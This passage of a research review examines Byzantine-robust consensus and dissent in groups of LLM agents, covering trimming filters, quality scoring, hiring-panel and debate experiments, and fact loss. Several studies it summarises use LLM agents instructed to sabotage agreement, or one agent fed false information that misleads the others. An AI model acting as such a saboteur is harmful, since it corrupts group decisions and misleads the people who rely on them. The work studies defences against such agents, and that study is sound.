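
Allowing for six faulty agents instead of two therefore triples the time within which agreement is guaranteed, even if none of the agents is faulty. However, *Collaborative Learning in the Jungle (Decentralized, Byzantine, Heterogeneous, Asynchronous and Nonconvex Learning)* (2020) finds that one round of communication can be enough when the number of faulty agents allowed for is small compared with the group.

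No equally careful rule is guaranteed to shrink the spread faster in a single round. With seven agents, two of them possibly faulty, and numbers that are all 0 or 1, an agent that sees five 0s and two 1s has to answer 0, since both 1s could be false. One that sees one 0 and six 1s has to answer 1. The answer to a list of three 0s and four 1s must then differ by at least 1/2 from one of those two answers. Two honest agents can receive this list and either of the others in the same round if the Byzantine agents report 0 to one and 1 to the other, so no such rule is guaranteed to more than halve the spread. Dolev and colleagues point out that this limit applies only to a single round, and that Byzantine agents may not be able to create this situation in every round.

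The guarantee that Gaucher and colleagues prove for their rule shows the same cost. If q is the number of Byzantine agents allowed for per honest agent, then on a complete network the fraction of disagreement left after each round is at most

2√q

With one Byzantine agent per 100 honest ones, at most 0.2 of the disagreement remains after each round, so it falls to 1 per cent of its initial level within three rounds. With 16 per 100, the fraction is 0.8 and the same reduction can take 21 rounds. At 25 per 100, or one agent in five, disagreement is no longer guaranteed to shrink. Gaucher and colleagues note that setting the method to tolerate more Byzantine agents makes it perform worse even when none are present.

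On sparse networks, the known guarantees are much weaker. In the proof by Vaidya and colleagues, the spread falls by at least a fraction αˡ/2 over l rounds, where α is the weight an agent gives each number it keeps and l is the number of steps one part of the group needs to influence all the rest. If agents average three numbers, α is 1/3, so the spread is guaranteed to fall by 1/6 in one round when l is 1, but by only 1/162 over four rounds when l is 4. Actual groups may converge far faster.

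### Fifteen LLM agents and a number

Anand and Pappas applied the filter to agents running on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small model. Each honest agent starts with a random number and reads the previous round's proposals in every round. Its prompt includes an instruction to move towards the bulk of the other proposals and a warning that there may be Byzantine agents. The Byzantine agents are also language models, instructed to propose numbers near 0 or near 50 to split the honest agents. The filter is ordinary code that trims the list of proposals before the model reads it, and the model then chooses a number itself. A group has reached consensus if all honest agents hold the same number in the last round, whatever that number is.

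The table shows the results on a complete network at a temperature of 0.5, a setting that controls how random the model's answers are. Each percentage comes from ten trials.

| Byzantine agents | Dropped from each end | Consensus without filter | Consensus with filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 10% | 100% |
| 4 | 4 | 30% | 100% |
| 0 | 6 | 60% | 100% |
| 2 | 6 | 30% | 100% |
| 4 | 6 | 20% | 100% |

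The first two rows assume that the number of Byzantine agents is known. In the others, the filter always allows for six, more than there are, and works just as well. At a temperature of 0.7, unfiltered groups with two or four Byzantine agents never agreed, while filtered groups agreed in 100 per cent of trials with two and 90 per cent with four.

Ten trials is a small sample, and the success rate without the filter varies a lot. The paper has five unfiltered batches with two Byzantine agents at a temperature of 0.5, some with longer deadlines. Their success rates range from 10 to 70 per cent, with 17 successes in 50 trials overall, so the 10 per cent in the first row makes the filter look somewhat better than it should. Ten successes out of ten are also compatible with a true rate as low as about 72 per cent. Still, the gap is too large and too consistent to be chance, and filtered groups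 also succeeded nearly 100 per cent of the time in a main experiment with 30 trials per setting.

The result without Byzantine agents is less certain, because even if the filter made no difference, all four failures would occur in the same batch of ten by chance about 9 per cent of the time.

### Why it might work

According to the theory, these groups didn't need a filter to agree. Every agent broadcast one number to all the others, so they all had the same list. If each honest agent had been a short program that averaged the whole list, including the saboteurs' numbers, and rounded the result, they would have reached consensus after one exchange. The honest agents failed because the language model doesn't apply one fixed rule to its input, which also stopped many of Berdoz and colleagues' groups from agreeing even without a saboteur.

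The filter leaves the model much less to decide. Fifteen random numbers between 0 and 50 cover a range of about 44 on average. After the filter drops six from each end, the middle three cover about 6. Agents that pick numbers within that range end up close together, even if they all pick different ones. In the next round, the numbers left after filtering are even closer, and since they are integers, they soon become identical.

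If this is the reason, the experiment only partly tests the effect of excluding extremists. In the test without Byzantine agents, the filter discarded 12 of 15 proposals, most of them unremarkable. The remaining three showed every agent roughly where the median was. A useful control would be to drop 12 proposals at random, the same 12 for everyone. If that raised agreement as much, the shorter list would explain the effect, and it would hardly matter how extreme the dropped proposals were.

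This would also explain why the filter did better than the theory suggests. Allowing for too many Byzantine agents slows the guaranteed convergence of agents that average, but filtering out more proposals may make the task easier for an LLM agent.

The Byzantine agents were also easy to defend against. They pushed towards both ends of the range, where the filter removes proposals, and were not told about the filter. With 15 honest agents, the condition N ≥ 3B + 1 allows at most seven Byzantine ones, but the filter kept working beyond that. Anand and Pappas attribute this to the crude attack and expect that Byzantine agents proposing numbers inside the honest range could get past the filter.

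### A network where the filter added little

Anand and Pappas also tried a network in which agents hear only some of the others. They checked every possible division of the group and found that the network met the condition of Vaidya and colleagues for up to four Byzantine agents. With four or fewer, groups usually agreed without a filter, and the filter helped only slightly.

Anand and Pappas conclude that filtering helps less when the network already provides robustness. That is hard to reconcile with the results for the complete network, which has every possible link and is therefore at least as robust as any other network of the same size, but where unfiltered groups did badly. Perhaps agents with fewer neighbours agreed more easily because they had fewer numbers to read, in which case the sparser network already had some of the same effect as filtering. They didn't test this.

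### Success by a deadline

The experiment doesn't measure how long groups take to reach consensus. A filtered group that agreed in round 2 counts the same as one that agreed in round 10, and a group that agreed early and then drifted apart counts as a failure.

The deadlines still give some information about speed. With six Byzantine agents, unfiltered groups never agreed, whether they had 10, 20 or 30 rounds, while filtered groups had agreed by round 10. The filter therefore sped up agreement in that setting, at least among the honest agents, the only ones whose agreement is counted. With no Byzantine agents, unfiltered groups agreed in 70 per cent of trials after 10 rounds and 90 per cent after 30. Nobody has measured whether the filter makes these groups faster.

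The task limits how widely the result applies more than the sample does. No agent has a preferred number and no number is correct, so discarding a proposal does no harm. Agents with leanings of their own, like Dhayalkar's, might not settle on the middle of a trimmed list. The filter also controls only what an agent reads, and Dhayalkar's small models often gave values outside the range they had seen.

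### Ranking answers that are not numbers

Most things LLM agents discuss can't be sorted from lowest to highest. Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, sort answers by quality instead. Each agent uses its language model to score its own answer and its neighbours' from 0 to 1. It then drops up to F neighbours whose answers score lower than its own, and revises its answer after reading the rest.

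For example, suppose an agent scores its own answer 0.7 and its six neighbours' answers 0.9, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2. With F = 3, it drops the last three. If it had scored its own answer 0.35, it would drop only the two that scored lower. The filter excludes answers that seem wrong to the agent, however common or rare they are. Because it removes only low-scoring answers, the network has to be (F+1)-robust instead of (2F+1)-robust. This lets information keep reaching every agent but doesn't guarantee that they will agree.

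The reader has to assign the scores. In an older method, agents report their own confidence and others trust the most confident, so a Byzantine agent can claim certainty. Lee and colleagues compared this method with the new filter on HMMT-25, a set of competition mathematics problems, using four honest agents running on GPT-5.6-sol and three adversaries. The honest agents got every problem right before they communicated. After six rounds, they were right 93 per cent of the time with the new filter and 10 per cent with the older method.

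So the filter limited the damage, but these agents would have done better without talking. Weaker agents did gain from the discussion. On MATH-500, another set of mathematics problems, the accuracy of agents running on Qwen2.5-1.5B rose from 43 to 60 per cent on one of the networks. The agents were never tested reading everything unfiltered, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the filter.

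Lee and colleagues measured accuracy rather than agreement, and a group can agree on wrong answers. On a third set of problems, AIME 2025, every agent using the older method on a complete network ended up with the wrong answer to every problem. If they had all copied the same confident adversary, they would have agreed perfectly, and the method would have looked successful in a study that measured only consensus.

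Filtering by quality also adds calls to the language model in each round. Seven agents that discuss for six rounds need 91 calls with the scoring step and would need 49 without it. A filter could therefore reduce the number of rounds and still make the group slower. The filter also depends on the judge, and Lee and colleagues warn that an overconfident agent may give correct answers low scores and discard them.

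Jo and Park (2025), in *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents*, do measure time. They compare their system with ones in which a leader proposes an answer and the others vote on it. When a Byzantine leader's proposal fails, the group has to start again, so the round is wasted, much like a banned editor's turn in the Wikipedia model. In Jo and Park's system, some agents write answers and evaluator agents score all of them at once on five criteria. The system combines the scores with a geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the evaluators' scores. This is the ordinary median when each score is a single number, and like the ordinary median, it changes little when a few scores are absurd.

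Consensus took about 221 seconds regardless of the number of Byzantine agents, while the time for the leader-based systems rose almost in proportion to that number. The comparison favours the new system, because Jo and Park simulated the worst case for the others, with one Byzantine leader after another. The new system's evaluators exchange scores once and a formula picks the winner, without agents persuading each other, so the process is closer to a vote than to a discussion. In a test with eight honest evaluators, the system still chose a correct answer when six Byzantine evaluators were added, but with seven it chose a Byzantine agent's answer.

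## What is lost when dissent is kept out of LLM deliberation?

On questions with a few possible answers, groups of LLM agents usually agree within a few rounds without excluding anyone. Excluding a dissenter therefore saves little time, and the group can lose a correct answer or a fact that only the dissenter had. How much the group loses seems to depend on whether the dissenter has information the others don't.

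Most of the evidence concerns agents with a minority answer, which isn't necessarily an extreme one. The options in a multiple-choice question don't form a scale, so an agent can be the only one to choose option C without being extreme.

### How readily ordinary groups agree

Shao (2026), in *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, had LLM agents repeat 100 human discussions of the Wason task, a puzzle about which of four cards to turn over to test a rule. Each agent ran on DeepSeek-V4-Flash and started from the answer that one participant had given before the discussion. Of the 45 human groups in which everyone posted at least one message, 51.1 per cent reached full consensus. The matching agent groups did so in 85.2 per cent of cases in chat mode and 95.6 per cent in reasoning mode.

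Agent groups took an average of 4.4 rounds to reach a shared answer in chat mode and 2.3 in reasoning mode. Even if exclusion brought agreement in the first round, it would save only 3.4 rounds in chat mode and 1.3 in reasoning mode.

The human consensus rate depends heavily on whose agreement counts. In the same data from all 100 groups, the rate was 24 per cent when the count included silent members' last recorded answers, and 57 per cent when it included only people who had posted.

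In *Who Convinced Whom?*, Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) found even more agreement in groups of three. Each group consisted of copies of one small model, which answered questions about knowledge, morals and safety. In a control condition, the same agents reconsidered their answers for the same number of rounds without seeing one another's. Among groups that disagreed at first, 94 to 99 per cent were unanimous by round twelve, compared with about 36 per cent in the control. Depending on the model, 70 to 90 per cent of all groups made no changes after the first round of discussion, although this count includes groups that agreed from the start.

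LLM groups often fail to agree on an arbitrary number, which seems to conflict with this, but in that task no number was better than another. When a question has a few options and one appears best, copies of the same model can converge on it even without communicating. When Shao hid the agents' messages from one another, reasoning-mode groups still reached consensus 91 per cent of the time, against 100 per cent with the messages visible. Excluding an agent from such a group could hardly speed up the others. Chat-mode groups depended much more on discussion, and their consensus rate fell from 87 to 31 per cent when the messages were hidden.

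Agreement is a poor guide to accuracy. Shao also replaced the letters and numbers on the cards with words such as "maple" and "lantern", which kept the logic but made the familiar puzzle harder to recognise. Reasoning-mode groups still agreed 98.7 per cent of the time, but the share that agreed on a wrong answer rose from 12 to 74 per cent.

### How often a minority changes the result

Batra and colleagues looked at groups that started with a 2–1 split and ended unanimous. In 73 to 83 per cent of them, depending on the model, the group settled on the majority's initial answer. The majority's answer would win two thirds of the time even if each group simply copied one of its three members at random.

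Excluding the lone dissenter from a group of three agents before the discussion would leave two who already agree on the answer that a majority vote would have given. The difference in accuracy between debate and an initial vote is therefore a rough estimate of the accuracy lost by excluding the dissenter. Debate was 1.2 percentage points more accurate than the vote for both Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-4-E4B. For Llama-3.1-8B the gain was 0.5 points, which could be due to chance. The loss would probably be larger on questions that divide the group, because these averages include many questions on which all three agents agreed from the start.

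Among Llama groups that reached unanimity, those that overturned their initial majority were right more often than those that kept it. Of the groups that agreed on the right answer, 36 per cent had overturned their initial majority, compared with 20 per cent of those that agreed on a wrong one. With Qwen and Gemma, the two shares were nearly the same.

Keeping the dissenter in the discussion was a weak safeguard, because the dissenter often gave in. When the initial majority was wrong, Qwen and Llama groups ended unanimous on that wrong answer 76 per cent of the time, compared with 54 and 43 per cent in the control. Over all the questions, unanimous errors were 3.1 to 7.4 percentage points more common after discussion than after separate reconsideration. A user who sees a 2–1 vote can tell that the answer is in doubt. Discussion often removes that sign of doubt after a round or two, and exclusion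 would remove it immediately.

In *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?*, Wu, Li and Li (2025) had teams of three or four agents solve logic puzzles in which some characters always tell the truth, some always lie and some may do either. Agents in a wrong majority switched to the right answer in 34.4 per cent of cases with gemini-2.5-flash, but in only 3.6 per cent with the weaker gemini-2.5-flash-lite in one of the teams. These switches were rare, but they added more to the final accuracy than any other kind of change, partly because the team's answer was a majority vote and a wrong majority could lose only if some of its members switched.

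The same experiments suggest a trade-off between agreement and accuracy. Teams that started without a clear majority were about 8.5 percentage points more accurate in their final answers than comparable teams, but they scored lower on a measure of how early and steadily the agents agreed. Agreement also fell about twice as much when a strong model started in the minority as when a weak one did. These are correlations, since Wu and colleagues did not assign the initial disagreement. Still, a rule that excluded whichever agent was delaying agreement would often exclude a strong model.

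In *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured the value of a correct dissenter more directly. They showed a GPT-4o agent four peers' answers and used the answer key to control how many were right.

| Correct peers out of four | The agent's accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5.6% |
| 1 | 14.0% |
| 2 | 61.2% |
| 3 | 89.2% |

Replacing the only correct peer with a wrong one lowers accuracy by 8.4 percentage points, while replacing one of two correct peers lowers it by 47.2, because the right answer then has one supporter against three. Removing a correct peer without replacing it might lower accuracy less, since it would not add another wrong peer.

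In ordinary debates among five GPT-4o agents, however, discussion helped as often as it hurt. Hao and colleagues compared groups whose agents read one another's reasoning with groups whose agents only reconsidered their own. By majority vote, both reached 77.35 per cent accuracy over 4,900 questions. Discussion corrected 107 group answers that were wrong after separate reconsideration and spoiled 107 that were right. All five agents were copies of one model with the same information and had only one round of discussion, so a dissenter could offer little except a different attempt at the same question.

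### When only the dissenter knows something

Dissent should matter more when agents hold different information. Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Multi-Agent Discussion Gains Less When Dissent Is Withheld* with a simulated hiring panel of five agents. The panel chooses between two candidates, and the better one is whichever has more positive findings in total. All five agents read a briefing with three findings for the weaker candidate and one for the stronger. Each agent also has private findings. An informed agent has five, four of which favour the stronger candidate. The others have three each, two of which favour the stronger candidate.

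Suppose one informed agent has 5 findings for the stronger candidate and 4 for the weaker, while each of the other four agents has 3 for the stronger and 4 for the weaker. The panel then starts with a 4–1 majority for the wrong candidate. If it excludes the informed agent, the other four agree at once and may stop there. But if no two agents hold the same finding, apart from those they all share, the four together have 9 findings for the stronger candidate and 7 for the weaker. They could correct their mistake by pooling their findings, but without a dissenter they have no obvious reason to.

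Mansuri and colleagues also built a mathematical model of when a correct minority can win. It has two possible answers, one right and one wrong, and separates what an agent believes from what it states. When an agent disagrees with the majority it sees, it behaves as follows:

- With probability c, it withholds its dissent and states the majority's answer. It then adopts that answer as its own belief with probability a.
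- Otherwise it states its own belief. It may then reconsider, with a probability equal to ρ times the share of visible answers that differ from its own.
- An agent that reconsiders reaches the right answer with probability r.

Now suppose almost everyone is wrong. Each correct agent faces a wrong majority, and the minority loses it to withholding with probability c · a. If the agent speaks up instead, its answer leads an average of ρ · r wrong agents to correct themselves. But the speaker also sees dissent all around it and changes to the wrong answer with probability ρ · (1 − r). The net gain from speaking up is

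γ = ρ · r − ρ · (1 − r) = ρ · (2r − 1)

The correct minority grows only if (1 − c) · γ is greater than c · a, which means that c must be below

c* = γ / (γ + a)

With a = 0.5, ρ = 1 and r = 0.8, γ is 0.6 and c* is about 0.55, so a correct minority can grow if agents withhold their dissent less than about 55 per cent of the time. If agents adopt what they state more readily, with a = 0.9, c* falls to 0.40. When c = 1, nobody hears any dissent and the minority can't grow. Excluding every dissenter would have the same effect on the remaining agents.

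The experiments used nine language models and three rounds of discussion. In each round, an agent gave a public recommendation and could reveal one of its private findings. The researchers also asked separately for its private answer. They varied the pressure to conform by telling some groups to answer honestly and others to value agreement. They measured the gain from discussion as the final accuracy minus the accuracy of an initial vote. The gain tended to be smaller the further a group's withholding rate rose above its own c*. The same pattern appeared on two other tests, HiddenBench and a set of medical diagnoses called MedEInst, but the result was unclear on MuSiQue, a set of questions that require facts from several documents.

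The term "withholding" may exaggerate how much the agents concealed. The measure counts every time an agent whose earlier private answer opposed the majority then stated the majority's answer, even if the agent had changed its private answer because of new evidence. With reasoning models, in most of the counted cases, the visible evidence supported the majority's answer and the agent's new private answer matched it.

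Mansuri and colleagues also directly controlled whether agents withheld dissent, using four models. When software replaced each agent's public answer with the majority answer that the agent could see, the gain from discussion almost disappeared. The replacement nearly guaranteed this, because the score counts public answers. The opposite test, in which the software published every agent's private answer, is more informative. It raised the gain only for gpt-4o-mini. The other three models already gave the same answers in public and in private, so there was little hidden dissent to reveal.

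Openness is therefore not enough if the other agents don't respond to dissent or never see the evidence behind it. In all six models that the researchers tested at both settings, groups gained more from discussion when reasoning was off or at its minimum than when it was on. Reasoning agents mainly shared findings that supported their own answer. The weaker gpt-4o-mini revealed more of the decisive findings and gained more from discussion. The mathematical model also predicted too few recoveries from a wrong majority, because it leaves out private findings that reach the group and change its answer. A dissenter's evidence may matter more than its vote, and a group could keep some of that value by collecting an agent's evidence before excluding it.

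### Facts that drop out of the discussion

Groups also lose information when no agent is excluded. In *The Deliberative Illusion*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) split the background to moral dilemmas and news stories into short factual statements and marked those whose omission could change the judgment. Each agent received some of the facts and a starting position of yes or no. After each round, they counted how many of the original facts still appeared in at least one agent's message.

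GPT-4.1 groups discussing news lost 67.8 per cent of the critical facts after three rounds when every agent read every message, compared with 19.2 per cent when the agents wrote without reading one another's messages. Losses exceeded 70 per cent in sparser networks. Gemini 3 and Qwen 3.5 lost much less, between 22 and 38 per cent. A fact counts as lost when no agent mentions it any longer, so some of the loss could be harmless summarising. But Wan and colleagues also found that the groups misjudged 19.2 per cent of the cases that a single model judged correctly from the full background.

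Positions converged at the same time, often towards the answer the model would have given alone. The majority's final position matched that answer in 59 to 76 per cent of cases, compared with 50 per cent expected by chance.

Telling agents to be stubborn preserved the variety of positions but made little difference to how many critical facts the group kept. An agent can keep voting "no" long after the group has stopped mentioning its reasons, so keeping dissenters in a group does not guarantee that their information is kept too. Combining different models helped more. Groups that combined GPT, Gemini and Qwen kept 59.8 per cent of the critical facts, against 35.7 per cent for groups with three versions of GPT. If the excluded agent is the only one running on a different model, removing it may therefore lose more information than its share of the group suggests, although none of these experiments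 tested this by removing an agent.

### When the dissenter is wrong

A dissenter can also mislead the group. In another test, Wan and colleagues gave one agent false information about a news story and a position opposed to the others'. The other agents had true but partial information. The false information appeared in 58.9 per cent of the groups' final answers, and only 12.6 per cent of the groups that picked it up early had dropped it by the end. GPT-4.1 had recognised all of these falsehoods when it read the full story alone.

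The malicious agent also drove out true information, leaving groups with 19.3 per cent of the critical facts. Wan and colleagues compare this with 46.5 per cent in groups without such an agent. But 46.5 per cent matches their main result for moral dilemmas, while their main result for news is 32.2 per cent. If 32.2 per cent is the right comparison, the loss is smaller but still considerable. Excluding this agent would probably have improved accuracy and the quality of the discussion.

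A wrong dissenter is more likely to mislead other agents when it gives a plausible argument. Hao and colleagues showed agents a wrong answer from one peer, in cases they had chosen because GPT-4o seemed easy to mislead. GPT-4o adopted the wrong answer 64.4 per cent of the time when it saw the answer alone, and 87.0 per cent when a plausible but false argument came with it. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash the figures were 20.0 and 37.2 per cent.

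In ordinary debates, peers helped somewhat more than they harmed when a right answer was available. After adjusting for how many peers supported the agent's first answer, Hao and colleagues found that about 33 per cent of wrong agents with at least one correct peer switched to the right answer after seeing the others' choices, while about 24 per cent of correct agents switched to a wrong one. But almost half of the wrong agents whose answers were otherwise stable had no correct peer.

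Reducing peer influence in general therefore gains little. Hao and colleagues predicted which agents were most likely to follow their peers and told the top fifth to judge independently. Harmful switches fell by 1.4 percentage points and helpful ones by 2.1, with no detectable change in accuracy. When the researchers instead used the answer key to select agents that had started out right and were at high risk of being misled, the same kind of instruction raised accuracy by 14.6 points. An exclusion rule faces the same difficulty, because disagreement is easy to observe but doesn't show which side is wrong. Filters that score answer quality are meant to solve this problem.

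### Minority answers and extreme opinions

In *Redundancy Is Not Independence*, Fadel, Fahs and colleagues (2026) measured how extreme opinions became on questions without a right answer. Groups of 25 agents, run on small Llama, Mistral and Qwen models, discussed abortion, climate policy, immigration or elections for ten rounds. Opinions were scored from −1 (strongly against) to 1 (strongly for). Each group started with 12 agents on each side and one neutral agent, so averaging with equal weights would have brought the group's opinions close to 0. For comparison, the same agents spent ten rounds alone, reading only their own earlier messages.

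In 98 of 108 runs, the group ended with less variety of opinion than the same agents had alone. The groups' average distance from neutral rose from 0.70 to 0.78, while that of the solitary agents fell to 0.60. In 53 runs, every agent that still took a side was on the same side, and in 21 of those the whole group ended at one extreme.

In such a group, the moderates become the dissenters, so the effect of a late exclusion depends on the rule used. Excluding agents near the ends of the range would eventually remove nearly everyone, while excluding agents far from the group's average would remove the moderates. At the start, when the average was near 0, both rules would have excluded mostly the same agents.

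Fadel and colleagues also tried to slow the loss of variety. Their most effective strategy countered exclusion by bringing back recent arguments for a side that had almost disappeared. It also let an agent change its opinion only if the opinion would move in the same direction whichever side's arguments the agent read first. Agents whose opinions had stopped moving had to answer a case for the opposite side.

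With this strategy, no group reached complete consensus and only five ended entirely on one side. In 91 of 108 cases, opinions were less extreme than in the matching ordinary run. Among groups that lost at least half of their initial variety, reaching that point took about four rounds on average instead of about three. Keeping minority arguments in the discussion may therefore delay agreement by a round or more and make the result more moderate. But the restriction on changing opinions would slow any group down, whatever arguments it read, so the recalled arguments may explain only part of the effect.
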